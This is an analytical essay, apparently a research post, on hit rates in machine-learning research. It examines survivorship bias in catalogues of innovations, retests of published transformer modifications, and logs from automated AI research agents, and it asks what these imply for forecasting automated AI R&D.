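The number of experiments needed to find each improvement matters for future progress because experiments need chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes software progress as trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers supply the ideas and use research compute to test them. A lab with enough compute for 1,000 tests a year would find 500 improvements if one idea in two worked, and 20 if one in fifty did.

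Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 shows how a list of successes can leave out compute spent on failures. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for every model the original paper reported training. This includes some failures, since the total for SwiGLU counts the weaker activation functions Shazeer tested. It leaves out experiments that no paper reported and ideas that failed and never entered the catalogue.

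Barnett acknowledges this and lists other omissions. Many papers introduced an idea using small models, and the catalogue often misses the later, larger experiments that established whether it still worked at that scale. The catalogue also leaves out the earlier research that each idea built on. It covers only pretraining and excludes innovations that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept to themselves.

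Counting the missing attempts could change Barnett's results significantly. By the catalogue's figures, a limit of 10²¹ operations per innovation would have allowed 18 of the 36 innovations. If each success had required fifty experiments of the same size, the limit would have allowed only 12. Barnett counts the compute for nine of those 12 as negligible. Most of the nine are ways of doing the same calculation more efficiently, which researchers can check without a long training run.

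Fifty full-sized experiments per success is probably too pessimistic, because researchers can stop a bad run early or try an idea on a smaller model first. Barnett points out that the published figures are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, since they might have managed with less. Even a rough estimate of how much compute goes into experiments that never appear in papers would help, and Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to get one.

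Among innovations in the catalogue that took more than negligible compute, the reported amount also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Improvements may be getting harder to find, or researchers may just have used bigger clusters once they had them. The number of failures per success may also have changed. If it grew by half each year, the total compute per success, including failures, would have grown by a factor of 3.8 a year instead of 2.5.

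Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also studies only ideas that survived. It selected algorithms that appeared repeatedly across families of models, on the reasoning that ideas that lasted were more likely to matter. This is a sensible way to learn what successful ideas contribute, but the sample can't show what fraction of ideas succeed, because every idea in it already had.

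### Secret successes and ideas dropped too early

Some gaps in the record make AI research look less successful than it is, because companies have good reason to keep their best improvements secret. Anthropic, a leading lab, takes this secrecy seriously enough that it redacted parts of METR's assessment.

Suppose university researchers try 900 ideas and 18 work, while a company tries 100 and 12 work. The overall hit rate is 3%. If the company publishes nothing, outsiders with a complete record of the university work will calculate 2%. Their estimate is too low because the company's ideas were better than average, perhaps because it had better research taste or could run better tests. If the company's hit rate had also been 2%, its secrecy would not have affected the estimate.

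Secrecy also affects the average gain, because a company that publishes its minor improvements and withholds its major ones makes the typical success look smaller than it is. This bias counteracts the winner's curse. But the company has already found the improvements it withholds, so they do not add to the number that an automated researcher working there could still find.

Labs have begun to release some information about their research as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. None of these measures shows how many ideas were tried, but if a lab reported its research compute and efficiency gains for several years, outsiders could work out how much research compute each doubling of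 efficiency had taken. Survivorship bias would not affect that estimate, because it would not rely on a list of successes. However, it would not show whether the lab had made a few big discoveries or hundreds of small ones.

Researchers also throw away good ideas. In the example with 1,000 proposals, ten of the 50 useful ideas fail the first test, and their inventors may never try them again. Small improvements are especially easy to miss. The idea with a true gain of 1.03× fails 85% of the time, and few people would publish the result. Other ideas fail because the test model is too small. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, which summarises the work of Gundlach and colleagues, describes the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers as strongly dependent on scale.

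So the ideas that researchers have already rejected may include many small improvements. An automated researcher could retest them properly, but it would have to repeat the comparison about eighteen times to give the 1.03× idea an 80% chance of passing with the same false-positive rate.

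## How often published model changes survive a retest

Measuring a hit rate requires testing every idea on a list in the same way and reporting the failures along with the successes. Two studies have come close to this for published changes to the transformer. Both tested how many gains transfer, meaning they persist in another codebase, on another task or at another model size. In both studies, most gains did not transfer. Retests of optimisers and of pruning (removing weights from a trained network) have been similarly disappointing.

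### Fifty-one variants in Google's code

In 2021 Sharan Narang and 15 colleagues at Google published *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt more than 40 modifications in the code for T5, a Google language model, and tested several versions of some, so their main results cover 51 variants. The baseline was a transformer with 223 million parameters (learned numbers). They trained every variant on about 34 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using nearly all the baseline's settings. They then trained each one further on language understanding, summarising and answering questions, and separately trained it from scratch to translate English into German.

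Of the 51 variants, 15 (29%) had a lower final pretraining loss than the baseline. Eight of the 15 had more parameters than the baseline, and some of those also needed far more computation. Only seven (14%) beat the baseline with the same number of parameters and operations. Five of those were gated layers like SwiGLU, so it may be fairer to count them as one idea. The other two were RMS normalisation, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network at a steady size, and a network with more but narrower layers.

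A stricter test would also require a variant to beat the baseline on all four tasks. Six of the 51 variants did, but two of those used extra parameters or operations. The remaining four (8% of the 51) were SwiGLU, two other gated layers and RMS normalisation. SwiGLU and RMS normalisation have since become standard.

Narang and colleagues noticed that most of the changes that helped either were minor, like a new activation function, or needed more computing resources, like a method that slowed training by almost 40%. Researchers had developed most of the other helpful changes in the codebase used for the retest, and several of the inventors, including Shazeer, were on the team. Perhaps an idea's success depends on details of the surrounding code more than its inventors realise. Survivorship bias could also produce this pattern, because researchers who develop an idea in one codebase are unlikely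 to publish it unless it works there.

The team repeated most of the tests after changing how the model keeps track of word order. Twelve of the 15 winners still beat the matching baseline. The other three were the network with more layers and two ways of arranging the tables that turn words into numbers. These three may never have been real improvements, because their original leads were 0.011 or less and short repeat runs of the baseline typically differed by about 0.005. SwiGLU led by 0.049 with one method of tracking word order and by 0.059 with the other.

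### Nineteen newer changes

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, asked the same question about a newer set of 19 changes, using models with 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters. The paper lists 20 methods because it includes the unmodified baseline. They trained every model on about 23 billion tokens with the same recipe and scored it by its average accuracy on 12 tests, most of them multiple choice.

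Zhao and colleagues trained the smaller baseline three times to see how much scores vary by chance, each time with a different random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. The three models scored 48.15%, 48.20% and 48.53%, a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. They called a change significant if its score was more than two standard deviations from the baseline's average. Six changes were significantly better than the baseline, six were significantly worse, and seven did not differ significantly from it.

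Testing 19 changes at the 5% threshold would give about a 62% chance of at least one significant result even if none of them had any effect. The usual strict remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides that threshold by the number of tests. Only two of the six improvements remained significant after this correction: Softpick, which changes how the model decides which earlier words to draw on, and HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalisation steps. When Zhao and colleagues trained HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters with three seeds, training collapsed each time within the first 3,500 of 44,000 steps.

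| Test of success | Changes that pass, out of 19 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above the baseline's average | 12 | 63% |
| Scores more than two standard deviations above it | 6 | 32% |
| Also passes a milder correction for multiple tests | 5 | 26% |
| Also passes the strict correction | 2 | 11% |
| Passes the strict correction and trains at 3 billion parameters | 1 | 5% |

This study's hit rate ranges from 32% to 5% depending on which row is quoted, though every row covers the same 19 changes and mostly the same training runs.

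HybridNorm only just passed the strict correction. Its corrected p-value was 0.027, so if none of the 19 changes did anything, there would be at most about a 3% chance of any of them scoring as far from the baseline as HybridNorm did. But the calculation ignores the error in the baseline's average, which comes from only three runs. Allowing for that error raises the p-value to about 0.11, and the hit rate would then be 5% even without the larger models. Softpick's result is more secure. Its first run scored 49.22% and two more runs averaged 49.18%, so there is little sign of the winner's curse.

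### Real gains that fail a strict test

Zhao and colleagues also trained 12 of the 19 changes at 3 billion parameters. Three collapsed, and two that had done badly at the smaller size did badly again. The other seven, all promising changes, beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

Two of those seven had not been significant at the smaller size, yet they came first and third at the larger one. Both combine another change with QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers a model uses to compare words. QK-Norm alone came second. At 1.2 billion parameters, its 0.53-point lead from a single run had failed the strict correction. Over three runs, its lead was about 0.64 points, judging by the test statistic that Zhao and colleagues report, so the correction probably rejected a real improvement.

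This is expected from such a demanding test. To pass, a change has to beat the baseline by about 0.63 points, and a change with a true gain of 0.5 points has less than a one in three chance of doing that in a single run. The Bonferroni correction is meant to avoid even one false success, which makes sense for a developer deciding whether to adopt a particular change, but someone estimating how many of the 19 ideas work also needs to consider missed successes.

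However, the seven positive results are weaker evidence than they look, because Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once and subtracted that one score to calculate all seven leads. If that run scored low by chance, all seven leads are too large. The chance of seven positive results by luck is therefore higher than the 1 in 128 that would apply to independent comparisons.

The baseline run at 3 billion parameters may have scored low by chance. The seven changes beat it by an average of 1.2 points, more than twice their average lead at 1.2 billion parameters. An unlucky baseline would widen the leads, but so would gains that grow with model size. If scores vary as little at 3 billion parameters as they do at 1.2 billion, bad luck can't account for leads of 0.9 points or more, but nobody has measured the variation at the larger size. Two more baseline runs there would have helped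 a lot, and each would have taken about three days.

If success just means beating the baseline at 3 billion parameters, at least seven of the 19 changes (37%) succeeded. The share could be higher, because Zhao and colleagues did not test seven others at that size.

### Retests that changed the idea

A gain may fail to transfer because it depended on the original code, or because the people repeating the test built something different. To check their own versions, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review them, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on a different make of chip and got almost the same score, 48.21% instead of 48.20%. This suggests that the hardware made little difference, but it doesn't test whether the 19 changes were implemented correctly. At least four of them differ from the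 published idea in a way that could matter.

Sigmoid Attention is the most striking case. Attention is the part of a transformer that decides how much each word should draw on the words before it. It scores each earlier word, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Sigmoid Attention instead passes each score separately through an S-shaped curve, so the weights need not add up to 1. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, found that this matched softmax in language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, although the larger model needed an extra normalisation step. In the retest by Zhao and colleagues, Sigmoid Attention's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower.

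The two versions keep the weights small in different ways. For a text of n tokens, Ramapuram and colleagues subtract the logarithm of n from each score before applying the curve, while Zhao and colleagues apply the curve and then divide the result by n. When n is 1,024, a word with a score of zero gets a weight of about 0.001 or less in both versions. A highly relevant word with a score of 10 gets 0.96 in the published version but only 0.001 in the retest, where no weight can exceed 1/1,024. Ramapuram and colleagues had already reported that a similar division performed poorly unless the scores also started with a suitable offset. Zhao and colleagues started that offset at zero.

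The accuracy in the retest is also suspiciously low. The model averaged 32%, roughly what it would get by guessing, which is hard to reconcile with an almost normal loss. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the drop to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 42% to nearly zero. They report that accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tests. Even if it had fallen by 8 points on all 11, the average would have dropped by less than 11 points, but the reported drop is 16.

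One possible cause is text length. Zhao and colleagues trained the model and measured its loss on blocks of 1,024 tokens, but many test questions are much shorter. If their code divides by the actual length, the weights for a 100-token question would be about ten times as large as during training. The test scores would then collapse even though the loss looked fine. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

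HyperConnections did badly too, scoring 2 points below the baseline at the smaller size and collapsing at the larger one. The method replaces the single running total of layer outputs in residual connections with several totals, and learns how to mix them. Zhao and colleagues suggest it may help only at far larger scale, and attribute its original gains to a model with 671 billion parameters. But *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported gains in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

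The retest also left out the mixing that the method does before each layer. When Zhu and colleagues stopped their model from learning its mixing connections, the loss rose by 0.021, about two-thirds of the improvement from the whole method at 1 billion parameters. They also trained on 500 billion tokens, while the retest used 23 billion. The missing mixing and the shorter training are at least as plausible explanations for the failure as model size.

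*mHC* (2025), though, found that the original connections do make large models unstable, and that limiting how the totals can mix prevents this. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses this repaired version in its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). So one of the clearest failures in the 19 study is now, in modified form, part of a major model.

Attention Residuals, which lets each layer adjust how much it draws on each earlier layer, also failed the retest, lowering accuracy by 6 points. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, reports gains from the method of about 3 points on the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark in trial models with 5 billion to 15 billion parameters. Yandex then used the method in its 80-billion-parameter model.

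Zhao and colleagues checked their code for Attention Residuals line by line against the original paper, but their formula divides the score for each earlier layer by the square root of the model's width, which is about 45 in the smaller model. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the original formula without this division. With the division, the smaller model would have to learn numbers about 45 times as large to favour one layer as strongly. Yandex also used a simplified version of the method in a very different kind of model, so the formula may not be the whole explanation.

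The fourth case is Softpick, the only one of the 19 changes to pass every test. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, wanted to stop models from putting large weights on irrelevant words, because this makes the models harder to compress. Their formula takes the exponential of each score, subtracts 1, sets negative results to zero and divides by a total. Zhao and colleagues use a different function, which calculates the ordinary softmax weights, subtracts 1/n and sets negative results to zero. In tests by Zuhri and colleagues, the published version roughly matched softmax at 340 million parameters but was about 2.5 to 6 points less accurate at 1.8 billion. The version that passed therefore seems to be a new formula that happened to work, not a published gain that transferred.

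These discrepancies make it hard to say what the study's hit rate measures. Three of the six changes that scored worse than the baseline may have failed because of how Zhao and colleagues built them, and their best result is not really a replication. An automated researcher working from published papers could make the same mistakes and discard good ideas as a result.

### Tuning, metrics and model size

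Both studies kept the training settings almost fixed, which makes the comparison simple but favours the baseline if researchers originally chose those settings to suit it. Narang and colleagues checked for this using the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. In its first configuration it had a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline at the same stage of training. They tried 25 other configurations, and only two improved on the first. The better of those reached 2.265, still worse than the baseline.

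The improvement came from reducing the number of repetitions from 16 to two and making the model slightly larger, which leaves little of the original idea. Narang and colleagues argue that a really useful change should work without much tuning, and that if tuning were the main problem, a few more of their variants would have happened to work well with the default settings. This is reasonable, but 25 runs on one method provide little evidence about the others.

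Some of the changes that failed in Zhao and colleagues' tests could well have worked with tuning. HybridNorm collapsed soon after the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reached its peak, so a lower peak might have prevented the collapse. *HybridNorm* (2025) reports stable training of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and, with a variant of the method, of a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. LayerScale, another of the six failures, multiplies each layer's output by a learned number that starts at 0.0001. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training run was too short for its layers to catch up, but they did not try a different starting value.

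The Yandex team had a similar problem and kept working on it. Their large model became unstable at the planned learning rate, although smaller models had trained without trouble. Of the published remedies they tried, some failed to fix the instability, some lowered benchmark scores, and one worked but slowed training by about 5%. They finally solved the problem by adding a small penalty for very large values. If they had tested each change once with fixed settings, they might have concluded that the whole design did not work at that size.

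Tuning matters for a forecast because it changes both the success rate and the number of runs per success. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas once each and five work. If it then spends 25 more runs on each of the 95 failures and gets ten of them to work, the success rate triples from 5% to 15%, but the number of runs per success rises from 20 to 165.

Whether a gain transfers can also depend on the choice of metric. Narang and colleagues found that models with lower loss usually did better on later tasks, with some exceptions. Transparent attention had a loss only 2% above the baseline's, yet it scored 54 on the SuperGLUE language benchmark while the baseline scored 72. Sigmoid Attention is a weaker example because a bug may have caused its low accuracy. Yandex also found that loss on held-out text poorly predicted how its models ranked on benchmarks.

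Small differences in loss can also be noise. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on the other make of chip, its loss changed by 0.015, more than the 0.012 improvement from QK-Norm. Its average accuracy hardly changed, but its accuracy on one of the 12 tests changed by almost 3 points. A researcher who reported only one test could easily mistake such a difference for progress.

The evidence is mixed on whether tests on small models predict results in larger ones. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters stayed ahead of the baseline, which suggests that a test at 1.2 billion is useful for predicting whether a change helps. The smaller test did poorly at predicting which change would help most, since Softpick fell from first place to sixth. The published version of Softpick did worse at the larger of its two sizes, and Attention Residuals helped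 in models larger than any that Zhao and colleagues trained. Neither retest went above 3 billion parameters, so both could have missed gains that appear only in larger models.

### How ideas got onto the lists

The hit rate in both studies is probably higher than it would be for everything researchers try, because nearly all the ideas had already looked good enough in somebody's experiments to be worth publishing. Zhao and colleagues chose changes that had public code or a detailed enough description, and at least one published test in a model with 500 million parameters or more. They added four to balance the categories. Narang and colleagues tested well-known proposals, including some of their own.

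Adding the best changes to the baseline is one thing that lowers the hit rate on these lists. Zhao and colleagues could not count SwiGLU or RMS normalisation as successes, because their baseline already included both. GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU, clearly beat the baseline in 2021, when the baseline used ReLU. In 2026, against a baseline that now used SwiGLU, it made no measurable difference.

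Other ideas were developed for different purposes. Ramapuram and colleagues wanted Sigmoid Attention to match softmax while running faster, so even a perfect replication might not have counted as an accuracy gain. Narang and colleagues tested several designs that share weights between layers, including one with less than a third of the baseline's parameters. They also tested the Funnel Transformer, which by their count needed about a sixth of the baseline's operations but ended with a higher loss. It might have passed a test based on compute-equivalent gain, although in practice it trained only about 23% faster.

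The lists also leave out whatever leading labs have kept secret and cover very few improvements to training data, which could bias the hit rate in either direction. The real hit rate is probably higher than the strictest figure of 5% for published architecture changes that are built as their inventors intended and given some tuning. It could easily be lower for untested ideas, which an automated researcher would mostly be working with.

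## How often ideas work when every attempt is recorded

AI agents can now run hundreds of machine-learning experiments without a person choosing each one. They usually log every attempt, so researchers can calculate the share that worked, which they can't do from published research. That share ranges from less than 1% to 88%. Much of the variation comes from what researchers count as an attempt and how good the model was before the search began.

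### The experiment loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who had earlier used modern ideas to improve the 1989 digit reader, set a coding agent to work on the training program of a small language model. He called the system autoresearch. The program was only 630 lines long, every experiment had the same time limit, and a single number decided whether a change had helped. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, used a slightly more elaborate version of the same loop:

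1. The agent reads the log of earlier experiments.
2. It proposes one change and writes down why the change might help.
3. It edits the code and checks that the new version stays within the limits on size and compute.
4. It trains the model.
5. It measures the result, for example the model's accuracy on images held back from training.
6. It adds the result to the log.
7. If the result beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous code. Then it starts again.

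A failed idea therefore stays in the log after its code is gone.

*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. That is a hit rate of about 3%. When Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model, its training time fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.12× if the hardware was the same.

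Karpathy's agent kept a change only if the new version beat the best score so far. But if it scored each version only once, a useless change could have been kept because of a lucky run. Suppose all 700 changes had been useless, so that only chance separated their scores. The first would have had a one in two chance of beating the original program, the second a one in three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on down to one in 701. Those chances add up to about six changes kept by luck alone. The agent kept 20, and the larger model trained faster with them, so most were probably real improvements, though a few could have been useless.

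### Tuning and new ideas

Karpathy called the results "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)" (quoted in the LessWrong post *An apple picking model for AI R&D*). Beyond routine tuning of settings, *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies only two architectural changes among the results he reported. If both were among the 20 kept changes, about nine in ten of those changes were tuning.

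Architectural ideas probably had a hit rate higher than two in 700, because most of the failures were likely attempts at tuning too. The rate for new designs was 2% if 100 of the experiments tried one, and 10% if only 20 did. Calculating the hit rate for new ideas from a log requires classifying the failures as well as the successes.

Some critics thought Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, older software that searches automatically for good settings and network designs. He replied that the older methods for finding network designs were far weaker than a language model, which can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Results from Chen and colleagues, who reused his set-up for a benchmark, support him. Their benchmark included a conventional tuner that could adjust only a fixed list of settings. Given up to 100 experiments, the tuner cut the time needed to reach a target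 quality from 600 seconds to 510. Six agent systems built on Claude Opus 5 cut it to between 210 and 270 seconds. The tuner was at some disadvantage because its list of settings came from work on a different goal, but the gap is large.

AI systems that are free to edit code may still make only shallow changes. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, the optimiser Muon made training 21% faster. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts this with two contributions from AI systems, which gained about 1% each. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls, and the other merged two operations on the chip. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines past records on seven optimisation problems, including this contest, and finds no clear acceleration in any.

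### Ideas generated and ideas tested

The choice of denominator matters most when an agent generates far more ideas than it can test. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that worked on three research problems for about a month. The system generated over 5,000 ideas and chose 1,100 to test, and Weng and colleagues count 21 of those as scientific innovations. That is about 0.4% of the ideas generated, or 1.9% of the ideas tested.

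The share of generated ideas that would have worked is probably between 0.4% and 1.9%, unless the experiments missed many good ideas or the system picked worse than chance. If the system had picked its 1,100 ideas at random, the 3,900 untested ideas would probably have contained about 74 more successes, and the share would be 1.9%. If it had picked perfectly, the untested ideas would contain no successes, and the share would be 0.4%.

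The 1.9% is close to Karpathy's 3%, but the two measure different things. Karpathy's agent could succeed by finding a slightly better setting, while Weng and colleagues wanted new methods that beat the best published ones. Their ideas also took far more computing time to test. The project used over 20,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), or about 950 for each innovation, according to the conference abstract for *DeepScientist*.

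A less ambitious project had a higher success rate. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an agent that tried to improve on existing papers. The agent needed about ten ideas per paper to find one that worked, and human reviewers rejected some of those ideas before any experiment.

In both projects, somebody has to judge what counts as a success. *CodeScientist* describes hundreds of automated experiments on AI agents and virtual environments, from which the system reported 19 discoveries. Outside reviewers assessed these discoveries, and the researchers checked the code and tried to replicate the results. Only six seemed both sound and new. The reported number of successes can therefore be about three times too high even when every attempt is recorded.

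### A hit rate that fell during one project

Safdar and Saadeldin followed one agent through roughly 100 experiments over ten weeks. They asked it to design an image classifier that could use attention to compare its channels (the different features it detects) but not to compare parts of the picture. The first 42 experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| Stage | Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change |
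|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 6 | 4 (67%) | 5.71 points |
| Training settings and layout | 7 | 5 (71%) | 0.32 points |
| Further variations | 29 | 6 (21%) | 0.17 points |

Someone who stopped after 13 experiments would have reported a hit rate of 69%. The next 29 had a hit rate of only 21%, which brought the overall rate down to 36%. The gains shrank much faster than the hit rate, so counting successes alone would have missed most of the slowdown.

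Even the 21% may be too high. On the usual 10,000 test images, 0.17 percentage points is 17 images, and the agent never checked how much its results varied between repeat runs. By the same reasoning as before, if all 29 changes were useless, the loop would still keep about three by luck, so several of the six late successes may have done nothing.

The agent didn't detect that its progress had stalled. Safdar and Saadeldin stepped in, gave it access to published papers and encouraged it to rewrite the model's code instead of adjusting settings. The share of experiments that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, and the hit rate recovered to 38%, although the average gain stayed at about 0.19 points. It is hard to tell which intervention helped because they made several at once, but the earlier low hit rate was evidently due in part to the kinds of changes the agent was trying.

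Reverting every failed change also limits what an agent can find. If a wider network and a lower learning rate each hurt on their own but help together, an agent that follows this rule will never combine them. Safdar and Saadeldin think the rule explains most of their agent's preference for small, safe changes, though they ran only one agent on one problem and did not compare the rule with a different one.

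When the project reached ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, only two of 18 ideas worked, for a total gain of 0.26 points. After the second success, the agent tried five variations on it, and all of them failed. It repeatedly told itself to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" but then proposed another variation. A sixth idea, which was different, also failed, and the researchers ended the project.

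### Weak and strong starting points

The early success on CIFAR-10 was due in large part to a poor starting design. The agent's first change was to add a feed-forward layer, which almost every transformer already has, so an agent that began with an ordinary transformer could not have improved it this way. That change alone raised accuracy by 21.4 points, about 80% of the 26.9 points gained on CIFAR-10 in the whole project.

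The highest hit rates come from a study that deliberately started from mediocre solutions. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) took eight past contests from the data-science site Kaggle, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds, and started each with a solution near the middle of the leaderboard. They asked three AI models for changes that would improve the score, and for others that looked reasonable but would make it worse.

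When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tried to improve the score, it succeeded 88% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 62% of the time, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 52%. Any improvement in a single run counted, however small. Intentionally bad ideas also raised the score 15% of the time for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and 27% of the time for Kimi K3.

The gap between 88% and Karpathy's 3% is therefore mostly due to how much room for improvement the code had, not which agent is better. A middling contest entry leaves out many known improvements, while Karpathy's program was written by an expert and kept improving during the search. A leading lab's training recipe has been worked on far more than either. For small changes to such a recipe, a rate of a few per cent seems more realistic than 88%, and it could well be lower.

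A low success rate can still produce frequent improvements if experiments are short. Karpathy's agent ran an experiment about every four minutes, so at 35 attempts per success it found something useful about every two and a half hours. If each test had taken a day, each success would have taken five weeks at the same rate. This is why it matters whether changes that work in tiny experiments still work in larger ones.

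### From ten minutes to an hour

Karpathy's 11% saving is the most direct evidence that changes found at small scale can help a larger model. Chen and colleagues instead tested whether changes found in ten-minute training runs still helped in hour-long runs.

In the benchmark, agents edited Karpathy's program to reach a fixed quality with fewer resources. They worked on nine targets, including model size, memory and training time. The agents ran about 8,600 experiments, and Chen and colleagues catalogued 32 distinct findings, 20 of which the agents had accepted as improvements. The ratio of 20 to 8,600, or 0.2%, would be a misleading hit rate because many searches worked on the same target and could find the same idea, and because the catalogue groups similar changes together.

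Chen and colleagues trained six of the winning programs, unaltered, for an hour. Halfway through, the six had matched the original program's quality with 28% to 43% less training time, data or optimiser steps, depending on the target. By the end, all six had fallen behind it. The original reached 0.930 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), while the six finished between 0.937 and 0.977.

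Part of the problem was the learning rate schedule, which the agents had tuned for short runs. In two of the programs, the learning rate fell to almost zero within half an hour, so those models could barely learn from the rest of their training. Lengthening the schedules might have fixed some of the programs, so the failure does not show that their other changes were bad.

Chen and colleagues got a better result in a second experiment, in which they gave an agent the collected discoveries and let it choose, combine and modify them in a new search with hour-long runs. The resulting model reached 0.911 bits per byte. It was the same size as the original and had a lower training loss for the same amount of computation. However, they compared it only with the original program, and not with a search that also used hour-long runs but started without the collection, so it is unclear how much the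 earlier discoveries contributed.

These models trained for longer but were no larger. Safdar and Saadeldin moved to a larger model, from about 6 million parameters to 22 million, and three of their agent's earlier decisions reversed. One concerned mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images. Turning it off had gained 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 with the smaller model, but turning it back on gained 0.77 points with the larger one. The larger model was also learning to recognise 100 categories instead of ten, so size may not explain the reversals. Like the retests of published changes, this suggests that a change that helps in one setting is a good candidate for the next but needs to be tested again.

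### Whether better choices raise the rate

An agent that could tell good ideas from bad ones in advance would need fewer experiments per success. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this skill, called research taste, in *TasteVal*. Their test covers designing experiments and interpreting results, but not choosing which problems to work on.

The researchers separated taste from programming by having the model under test describe each experiment in words and using the same coding agent to write and run the code for everyone. They recruited 24 human experts to work in the same way on eight tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

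The score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model needed 20, its multiplier is 2×. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3×, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15× to 4.37×. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is good evidence that the best models now choose experiments at least as well as experts do on tasks of this kind. It is less direct evidence about hit rates. A researcher can reach a result in half the time because twice as many ideas work, because the ideas that work are bigger, or because the tests use shorter runs. The models' final results have improved more slowly than their speed. Relative to the expert's result, the best final scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the tasks to give quick feedback and easily checked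 results, which much research lacks.

Bansal and colleagues tested judgement more directly by asking five models to predict the effect of each idea before anyone trained anything. Opus 5.5 again did best, predicting the direction correctly for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, so they accounted for about half of the variation in the results.

R² is the square of the correlation, so the correlation here is 0.7. If predictions and results both follow bell curves, an idea whose prediction is two standard deviations above average will, on average, have a true effect 1.4 standard deviations above the mean (0.7 × 2). Running only the top-ranked idea in a large batch would therefore capture about 70% of the gain from the batch's best idea. For Kimi K3, with an R² of 0.13, it would capture about 36%.

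Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When an idea improved the score by one standard deviation, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of only about 0.61 on average. But someone choosing experiments knows only the prediction, so it is more useful to estimate the actual improvement from the predicted one. Dividing R² (0.49) by the slope (0.61) shows that when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.80. For this purpose the predictions are slightly too optimistic, and the winner's curse applies to predicted gains as well as measured ones.

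If a forecaster had screened the changes in Karpathy's run, it might have correctly judged 82% of the 20 good ones and 82% of the 680 bad ones. An agent that tested only the changes this forecaster approved would have run about 139 experiments instead of 700 and found about 16 of the 20 improvements. The hit rate would have risen from 3% to 12%.

The real benefit would probably be smaller. Karpathy's agent had already used its own judgement to choose the 700 experiments, so a second opinion from a similar model would add less. Many small changes also have almost no effect, and Bansal and colleagues found that it is easier to predict whether a change will help or hurt when the smallest effects are excluded. Their 82% comes from a set where half the ideas were meant to fail, on problems where a single good idea could greatly improve the score.

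Models do worse when no quick experiment can settle the question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. These figures measure agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

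The way an agent organises its search may matter as much as its judgement. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, four systems built on the same model all cut training time to 270 seconds, but one needed 12 experiments and the others needed 39, 50 and 99. Each count comes from a single search, so luck could explain some of the difference. Still, a simple method that tried one change at a time came second overall with both models in the benchmark, ahead of several much more complicated systems.

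### Inventing a method

Most of these experiments make small changes to one program and judge them by one score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that success on such narrow, easily checked tasks is a limited guide to research in general. Epoch AI's InnovationEval attempts to test something harder. Owen and Bye (2026) describe its first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

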